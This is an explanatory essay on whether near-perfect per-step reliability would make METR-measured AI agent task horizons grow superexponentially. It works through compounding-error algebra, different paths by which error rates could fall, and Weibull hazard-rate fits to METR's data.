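# Does near-perfect per-step reliability make AI agents' task horizons grow superexponentially?

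## What a task horizon measures and what the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands or code it produces, returns the output and prompts it for the next action. This repeats until the agent submits a result or reaches its limit of time or text. The task horizon, one of the most widely used measures of such agents, is the task length at which the agent's probability of success on a fitted curve is a stated value, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. On software tasks, the horizon of the best agents has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

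Some forecasters expect that pace to keep quickening, partly because of an argument about reliability. A long task is a chain of steps, and a single mistake can spoil it. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per step should therefore complete chains about twice as long, and an agent that makes almost none should complete chains of almost any length. The question is whether near-perfect per-step reliability makes horizons grow faster than exponentially.

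### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

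Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, were timed doing the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that they chose this measure because some people take many times longer than others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no successful human run for them.

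Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time:

S(t) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The fit supplies two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the 50% horizon: when t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a later analysis of its own modelling choices, METR gives the horizon at any other success level q by turning the curve round:

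H(q) = h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figure for GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 0.82, so the curve predicts success rates of about 94% on five-minute tasks and about 26% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is typical of the four- to sixfold differences Kwa and colleagues found.

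The same formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish such figures. According to a January note on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026), measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. Any argument about agents that hardly ever fail therefore has to rely on horizons measured at 50% or 80% success.

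Estimates of individual horizons are also rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the enlarged suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the upper end of the curve. Growth rates are more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error in the length of a task shifts all agents' horizons together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human completion times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

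### What the number does not mean

A task horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current figures. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

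The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. It also describes company heads who changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. First, the human times are based on how long a capable newcomer takes, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee would often be much quicker. Second, the tasks come from a few technical fields. Third, the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

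Those differences are large. According to the January note, the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general capability index and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison rests on an extrapolated horizon, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with METR's warnings about messy work.

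Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same 50% success rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every task, nearly all of the tasks would have shown mixed results.

### Human time and the number of steps

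In the reliability argument, a task's length is the number of steps it takes, while METR measures length in the minutes a person needs. Applying the argument to METR's measure relies on an unstated assumption that the two are proportional, so that a task that takes a person twice as long has twice as many steps at which the agent could go wrong.

Rein, a researcher at METR, told Filan that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires. He said he expects this number to track human time, though it is harder to estimate. He gave one of the longest tasks as an exception. It is to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, which means finding two different inputs that produce the same output. Much of the time goes into working out which published attack to adapt, so the task depends more on expertise than on a long sequence of actions.

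METR's definition of a task does prevent a batch of short, independent problems from counting as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because different people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is closer to the chain of dependent steps that the argument is about.

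Steady exponential growth in the number of steps an agent can manage can mean steady exponential growth in its horizon even if steps aren't proportional to human time. If the number of steps grew with the square root of human time, for example, halving the error per step would double the number of steps an agent could manage and quadruple its horizon. Doubling times would be shorter, but they would stay constant. An uneven relation matters more, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found evidence of one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the data to determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An agent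 that improved at a constant rate would move through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and its doubling time would shrink for a while for reasons unrelated to how errors compound over steps.

### Exponential, superexponential, infinite

Growth is exponential when the calendar time the horizon takes to double stays constant, and superexponential when this doubling time keeps shrinking. Superexponential growth can continue forever without the horizon becoming infinite. But if doubling times shrink fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period and the horizon reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called finite-time divergence.

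The table follows a one-hour horizon that first doubles after 12 months. It gives the month in which the horizon reaches each length.

| Horizon | Exponential: every doubling takes 12 months | Superexponential without divergence: 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on | Finite-time divergence: 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 hours | 36 | 22 | 21 |
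| 16 hours | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 hours | 120 | 35 | just under 24 |
| about 1 million hours | 240 | 43 | just under 24 |
| infinite | never | never | 24 |

In the middle column, the doubling times are 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the horizon is finite at every date. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings fit within 24 months. The two columns differ by only one month when the horizon reaches 8 hours. With METR's error bars, the first few doublings would not be enough to tell the two patterns apart.

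### The argument

Set out in full, the case for superexponential horizons runs as follows.

1. An agent completes a task only if it gets every step right.
2. Mistakes strike at a constant rate per step, and the agent does not repair them.
3. The length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse of its per-step error, the probability of a mistake on one step.
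4. Per-step error is falling steadily towards zero.
5. Task horizons will therefore grow superexponentially, or even reach infinity at a finite date.

Part of the appeal comes from how agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original results, observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This is unsurprising under the first two premises, since an agent that errs once in a thousand steps would still fail half of all tasks of about 700 steps. Cutting its error rate to one in two thousand would double the horizon but barely change its score on any test of single steps.

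The conclusion depends on how the error rate falls, and "steadily" is too vague to specify that. An error rate that halves every year falls steadily but never reaches zero, while one that drops by the same amount every year also falls steadily and reaches zero on a predictable date.

Forecasters care about the answer because it can move their predicted dates by many years. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation, which assumes a constant doubling time, put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A shrinking doubling time would bring such dates forward. The January METR note examined the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It found that the one parameter governing how fast successive doublings get easier or harder can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

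## How task length depends on per-step error, and how fast error must fall for it to diverge

One line of algebra captures the first three premises of the argument. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting through two steps is p², through three steps p³, and through n steps pⁿ. The step horizon H is the number of steps at which that chance has dropped to a chosen success rate s:

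p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln p = ln s, and therefore

H = ln s / ln p

The formula becomes simpler when errors are rare. With the per-step error written as ε = 1 − p, the logarithm ln(1 − ε) is then almost exactly −ε, so

H ≈ −ln s / ε

For a 50% horizon, −ln s is 0.693, so an agent that errs on 1% of its steps has a horizon of about 0.693 / 0.01, or 69 steps. This approximation is within 1% of the exact value at that error rate, but about 5% too high for an agent that errs on 10% of its steps. The table uses the exact formula.

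| Per-step error | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in error makes the horizon about ten times longer, which is the inverse proportion the reliability argument relies on. The table also shows that the horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is high. With an error rate of one step in a thousand, tasks can be only ten steps long if the agent must succeed 99 times in 100.

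The ratios between the columns barely change with the error rate. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. Each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) takes another two years.

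An agent's horizon doesn't depend on how finely a task is divided into steps. If an agent errs on 0.1% of steps, it fails in just under 1% of ten-step blocks, and its 50% horizon is about 69 blocks, which is the same 693 steps. Ord applies this to tasks measured by the time they take humans. If failures occur at a constant rate, a 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. On that assumption, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.5% per minute of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of roughly 12 hours corresponds to about 0.1%.

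### Two readings of the formula

The formula first became widely known as an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta, presented the argument in March 2023 at a debate at New York University and repeated it a year later in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). Language models are usually autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. LeCun pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the correct part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

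With an error of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The phrase "diverges exponentially" on his slide means that answers stray from the correct ones as they get longer, not that the task horizon goes to infinity.

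The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent. A version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors", but the Harvard version leaves them out. The second is that a text that has left the correct part of the tree never gets back. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra, but leaves open whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output.

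In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues presented the same formula as a reason for optimism in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their Proposition 1 states that, with constant, independent step accuracy p and no self-correction, the task length at which a model achieves success rate s is ln s / ln p, rounded up to a whole step. They credit LeCun with similar assumptions but draw the opposite lesson. Because small errors compound into failure on long tasks, small improvements in accuracy make much longer tasks achievable.

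They measure the effect by differentiating the formula. Near perfect accuracy, a small gain Δp lengthens the 50% horizon by about

ΔH ≈ 0.693 · Δp / (1 − p)²

The same gain in accuracy adds four times as many steps when the remaining error is half as large, because of the square in the denominator. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy and about 8 steps at 99%. Going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347 steps and doubles the horizon.

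Each of the three gains would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions. This is the illusion in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues offer the proposition as an illustration, and their experiments, which measure accuracy over many consecutive steps, go beyond its assumptions.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) explains the contrast with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each interval. Her progress has a limit, because no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. The other wants the agent to work on longer and longer tasks at a tolerable failure rate. He faces no such limit, since each halving of the error multiplies the task length by the same factor.

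LeCun and Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra, but LeCun holds the error fixed and finds that success collapses as the answer gets longer, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate fixed and find that the task gets longer as the error falls. LeCun's pessimism therefore also depends on the claim that the error cannot fall far without a new kind of model. Progress since 2023 is evidence against this, because agents built on autoregressive models now complete tasks that take people many hours. By LeCun's formula, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time has an unrecovered error rate of about 0.0007% per token. This low figure could reflect fewer mistakes or more repairs, but in either case the error in the formula has fallen a long way.

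### Why the formula alone predicts no growth rate

The task horizon is a hyperbolic function of per-step accuracy p, so it rises ever more steeply as p increases and goes to infinity as p approaches 100%. The formula does not include time, so a forecast also needs an assumption about how quickly accuracy approaches 100%. If accuracy improves more slowly as it gets closer, the slowdown can exactly cancel the steepening of the curve.

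The horizon is close to 0.693 / ε, where ε is the per-step error, so the horizon's doubling time is the time the error takes to halve. The horizon grows exponentially if that time is constant and superexponentially if it keeps shrinking. It becomes infinite at a particular date only if the error reaches zero, or comes arbitrarily close to it, by that date.

The table applies this rule to five paths the error could take. Here ε₀ and H₀ are the error and horizon at the start, and t is the time since then.

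| How the error falls | Error at time t | 50% horizon at time t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a constant factor each year | ε₀ · e^(−rt) | H₀ · e^(rt) | Exponential growth |
| By a constant number of percentage points each year | ε₀ − at | H₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = ε₀/a | Finite-time divergence at T |
| By a factor that itself grows each year | ε₀ · e^(−kt²) | H₀ · e^(kt²) | Superexponential growth, finite at every date |
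| As a power of computing power, which grows exponentially | ε₀ · e^(−αgt) | H₀ · e^(αgt) | Exponential growth |
| Towards a floor f above zero | f + (ε₀ − f) · e^(−rt) | Levels off at about 0.693 / f | Saturation |

Accuracy keeps improving in all five rows, and in all but the last it gets arbitrarily close to perfect. But only two rows give superexponential growth, and only one gives an infinite horizon.

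### Two kinds of steady progress

Suppose an agent starts with a 1% error rate per step, and its developers halve that rate every four months. After two years and six halvings, the error rate is about 0.016%, and the 50% horizon has grown from 69 steps to about 4,400. After another two years, the horizon is about 284,000 steps. The horizon doubles every four months, however reliable the agent has become.

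Suppose instead that the error starts at 1% and falls by 0.05 percentage points every month, reaching zero in month 20. The first halving, from 1% to 0.5%, takes ten months. The next, from 0.5% to 0.25%, takes five months, and the one after that takes two and a half. All the halvings fit into the 20 months, so task length diverges in finite time.

| Month | Error, halving every 4 months | 50% horizon (steps) | Error, falling 0.05 points a month | 50% horizon (steps) |
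|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 10 | 0.18% | 392 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 15 | 0.07% | 932 | 0.25% | 277 |
| 19 | 0.04% | 1,865 | 0.05% | 1,386 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 2,218 | 0 | infinite |
| 24 | 0.016% | 4,436 | – | – |

Either path could be described as "steady gains in reliability". On a chart of accuracy, the path where error falls by 0.05 points a month is a straight line up to 100%, while the halving path flattens as it nears the top. On a chart of error with a logarithmic scale, the halving path is straight and the other falls ever more steeply. A forecaster who extends the straight line on the accuracy chart predicts an infinite horizon in month 20, while one who extends the straight line on the logarithmic chart predicts a horizon that is always finite.

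The agent whose horizon diverges has the shorter horizon of the two until the last three weeks before month 20. The length of an agent's horizon today therefore does not show whether divergence is near, and the useful evidence is whether its doubling times are shrinking.

Sinha and colleagues calculated which path of accuracy would produce the steady exponential growth that METR measured. With t counted in doubling times, it is

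p(t) = 2^(−1/2^t)

Putting this into the formula gives a 50% horizon of exactly 2^t steps. The agent starts with 50% accuracy and a horizon of one step. The first doubling requires accuracy to rise 21 percentage points, to 71%. The second requires 13 points and the third 8. The tenth, from 512 to 1,024 steps, requires only 0.07 points. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, the ten doublings would take just under six years.

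Horizons can therefore grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy diminish, so scores that level off near 100% don't show that progress is ending. But this doesn't support the claim that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. If accuracy gains diminish at the rate Sinha and colleagues calculated, growth is only exponential. Superexponential growth requires each halving of the error to take less time than the one before.

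If per-step error halves at regular intervals, the task horizon grows slightly more slowly as the agent becomes more reliable. Halving the error from 50% to 25% multiplies the 50% horizon by 2.4. The next halving, to 12.5%, multiplies it by 2.15, and the one after that by 2.07. The factor approaches 2 as errors become rare, so growth approaches an ordinary exponential in the near-perfect range, which is where the argument for superexponential growth is supposed to apply.

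### Acceleration, computing power and floors

The third path in the table shows that horizons can grow superexponentially yet remain finite at every date, because the error never reaches zero. Suppose the error starts at 1% and follows ε₀ · e^(−kt²), with k chosen so that the first halving takes a year. The error then halves three more times in the second year and five more in the third. The 50% horizon is 138 steps after one year, about 1,100 after two, 35,000 after three and 4.5 million after four.

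The LessWrong essay *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that an agent cannot have an infinite horizon if it has any chance of making an unrecoverable error. Such an error is bound to happen on a long enough task, so the success rate tends to zero. This is correct for errors that can occur at any step, and it rules out the infinite horizon in month 20 unless the per-step error reaches zero. It does not rule out the third path, because superexponential growth does not require the error to reach zero.

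The essay also predicts that growth will stay exponential if random slips limit agents, and become superexponential if a lack of intelligence limits them. Its example of a task that is long but not hard is extending a video game from a few levels to a great many. But random slips imply exponential growth only if developers reduce them by a constant factor each year.

The link to computing power gives one reason to expect a constant factor. Fogelson and colleagues start from validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Once they subtract the part that no model could predict, the loss L is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability of producing the right token, so that probability is e^(−L). The chance of getting T tokens right in a row is e^(−LT), and the error on the whole answer is about LT when it is small. In studies of large models,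 L falls as a power of the computing power C that goes into training:

L = A · C^(−α)

The error therefore falls as the same power of C. When C grows exponentially, as it has for leading models, the error shrinks by a constant factor each year and the horizon grows exponentially.

This derivation explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error would take about 90 times as much training compute, using the exponent from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how models improve with scale. If effective compute, which includes gains from better hardware and algorithms, grew tenfold every year, the error would halve only about once every two years. To halve it every seven months, effective compute would have to grow roughly 2,200-fold a year. Either the error on an agent's steps falls much faster with compute than the error in predicting text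 does, or most of the improvement has come from elsewhere, such as training on agent tasks, better tools and the correction of mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues do cite a power law that relates training compute directly to measured horizons, although some of the horizons behind it were inferred from benchmark scores.

The exponential result also depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially. If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, the error would fall as a power of time, and each doubling of the horizon would take longer than the one before.

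A floor on the per-step error would also slow growth, but it would be hard to notice early on. Suppose the error starts at 1% and the part of it above a floor of 0.01% halves every four months. After a year the 50% horizon is 518 steps, compared with 554 without a floor, a difference far smaller than METR's error bars. After two years it is 2,700 steps instead of 4,400. After four it is about 6,800 instead of 284,000, and it can never exceed 6,931. The data would fit ordinary exponential growth until the error fell to a few times the floor.

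### Which path to expect

It is more natural to expect the error rate to fall by a constant factor each month than by a constant amount. One reason is that a constant amount requires developers to remove a growing share of the remaining errors. If the rate starts at 1% and falls by 0.05 percentage points a month, they must remove 5% of the remaining errors in the first month, 10% in the eleventh, 20% in the sixteenth, and all of them in the twentieth. Yet the last errors are presumably the rarest and strangest, and so the hardest to remove, because developers tend to find common ones first.

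A straight-line fall in error also cannot continue, because it would give an impossible error of minus 0.05% in month 21. The path has to bend by month 20, and the predicted horizon depends on where it bends. If the error stops falling at 0.01%, the horizon is 6,931 steps, and if it stops at zero, the horizon is infinite. The earlier months of a straight line don't show which will happen. Benchmark scores usually flatten as they approach 100%. According to Fogelson and colleagues, they tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The middle of an S-curve looks straight, which may be why people are tempted to extend the line to the top.

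Engineers who have worked on reliability describe equal amounts of work as cutting the error rate by a roughly constant factor. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the work was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Each further nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, as in the move from 90% to 99%.

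Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability during his roughly five years there. That would mean failures halved every six to nine months, a range that includes METR's seven-month doubling time. However, he was unsure of the count, and driving is a very different task from programming, so the match is probably a coincidence. The observation about effort does carry over, and it comes from a field where people spent years trying to reach near-perfect reliability.

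Training data could explain the constant factor. We can model a task as a random selection of subtasks from a large pool, with longer tasks containing more subtasks. The per-step error is then the share of the pool that the agent cannot handle, even with tools and retries. An agent that can handle 99% of the pool will complete about half of tasks with 69 subtasks.

Agents do badly on subtasks that resemble few of their training examples. More data therefore reduces the share of subtasks they fail, but with diminishing returns, because each new batch contains fewer unfamiliar cases than the last. In machine learning such returns often follow a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. Developers have increased their data roughly exponentially, so it has doubled at roughly regular intervals. The share of failed subtasks would then also halve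 at regular intervals, which would make horizons double at regular intervals, as METR observed.

Manufacturing follows a similar pattern, known as Wright's law, in which the cost of a product falls by the same fraction each time cumulative production doubles. When production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially over time, and if production slows, cost falls more slowly too. Similarly, if data drive horizons, horizon growth should slow if developers run short of relevant examples or of the computing power to generate them. Extrapolating from past horizons would not predict that slowdown.

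The mechanism does not explain the power law it assumes, and it leaves out the gains agents make by reasoning longer without more training. It also attributes failure to a missing skill, whereas LeCun's version attributes it to a random slip. Both give the same formula when averaged over many tasks, but they predict different results when an agent repeats a single task. An agent that slips at random should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, while one that lacks a needed skill should fail every time. GPT-5 always solved a third of medium-length tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that missing skills cause many of its failures.

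Measured horizons also fit an error rate that falls by a constant factor in each period. Ord points out that if the failure rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success level double every seven months. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The horizons are not independent evidence for a constant factor, because it is circular to infer the error rate from them and then use it to explain them. The agreement between the two success levels is more informative, because it suggests that progress has stretched the whole success curve rather than only improving results on tasks of middling length.

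Cutting the failure rate by some factor at every point of a task lengthens all horizons by that factor only if the rate is constant throughout the task, although Ord states that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. If failures come mostly early in a task, halving the rate throughout more than doubles the horizon, because the extra length falls where failures are rarer. The curve's shape therefore affects how much each halving lengthens the horizon, but if that shape stays the same over time, halving the error at regular intervals still gives exponential growth.

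Horizons could still grow superexponentially if research effort keeps growing. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as in the march of nines, then nines arrive faster when developers do more work each month. A company that doubled its effective research effort every year, through more staff, more computing power or AI systems that do part of the research, would halve its error rate in less and less time, and the growth of its horizons would accelerate. That acceleration would come from the growth in effort, and it would be just as large for an agent that errs on one step in a hundred as for one that errs on one in a million.

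## Whether agents fail at a constant rate per step

The formula H ≈ −ln s / ε assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong on the last step of a task as on the first. Evidence on this assumption comes from how success rates fall as tasks get longer and from experiments that score an agent's errors step by step.

### The half-life model

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the fraction surviving falls exponentially over time. Radioactive atoms follow this pattern because they are no more likely to decay after a thousand years than after one.

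In May 2025, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applied this model to METR's data, measuring time in minutes of human work instead of clock time. Under this model, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable number instead of two. However, he judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. He also checked the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which is 0.32 if the failure rate is constant. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the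 time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant, and only on METR's tasks. He also warned in a footnote that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging over them would make the rate appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

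The results for people did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. A constant rate predicts 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the group mixed people of different ability.

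### A failure rate that falls as tasks get longer

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton, writing on his blog, fitted METR's data with the next simplest survival curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and the shape parameter κ determines how the risk changes with length. The failure rate at length t is κ · λ^κ · t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The rate rises with length if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. If κ is 0.6, the rate drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

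Hamilton's estimates of κ were significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who concluded in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts κ near 0.6 for most agents and at about 0.37 for humans.

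The Weibull horizon follows in the same way as the simpler formula. Setting the chance of success equal to s gives

exp(−(λH)^κ) = s

(λH)^κ = −ln s

H = (−ln s)^(1/κ) / λ

As long as κ stays the same, the numerator is fixed for any chosen success rate, so halving λ doubles the horizon at 50%, 80% and every other level. The horizon is still inversely proportional to λ, even though the failure rate is no longer constant. According to Ord, κ has changed little as models have improved, and nearly all the progress has come from lower λ.

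However, the failure rate at any given length is proportional to λ^κ rather than λ, so halving that rate at every length multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 2.7 when κ is 0.7. If developers halved the failure rate every seven months, horizons would double every 4.9 months.

The table shows what different values of κ imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| κ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
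|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 | 1.7 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 17 seconds | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 6 seconds | 9% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.05 | under 0.1 seconds | 22% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.17 to 0.25, which corresponds to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes instead of 25. The last row of the table also agrees with the human results, since its 16-hour tasks are eight times as long as the 50% horizon, and 12 hours is eight times the human 50% horizon of an hour and a half.

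The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. As METR points out, better results on very long tasks can make the curve shallower and so lower an agent's 80% horizon. The data also don't favour the Weibull over METR's logistic curve. METR (2026) fitted a range of curves and tested each on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. The two differ greatly at high reliability, where Ord reports that the Weibull gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as the logistic does. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

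Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. He therefore expected its κ to be closer to the human value, but found that its κ was similar to that of other agents and its λ was similar to that of humans. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any one model.

A falling failure rate could give an agent an infinite horizon without perfect reliability. If all of an agent's failures came in the first hour of work and 60% of its attempts survived that hour, it would succeed on 60% of attempts at tasks longer than an hour, and its 50% horizon would be infinite. This requires the total risk to stop growing as tasks get longer. On a Weibull curve the total risk is (λt)^κ, which grows without limit for any κ above zero, so even the human value of 0.37 gives a finite horizon. METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and no curve fitted to them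 can show what happens far beyond that.

### Whether the rate falls within a task

METR's success curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not follow an agent through a single task. A curve with κ below 1 shows that agents fail at a lower rate per minute on eight-hour tasks than on ten-minute tasks, but it doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task.

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, with a constant failure rate of 0.1% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 2% per minute. The agent succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, which implies an average failure rate of about 1% per minute. Its success falls from 40% on four-hour tasks to 31% on eight-hour tasks, which implies only about 0.1% per minute. The apparent rate drops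 tenfold because the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at four hours, so the further decline in success comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly METR's logistic curve. Tasks on which the rate rises could also produce it. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that the true value within tasks is at least 0.6. In one simulation, tasks varied in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate, and the fitted κ was 0.53.

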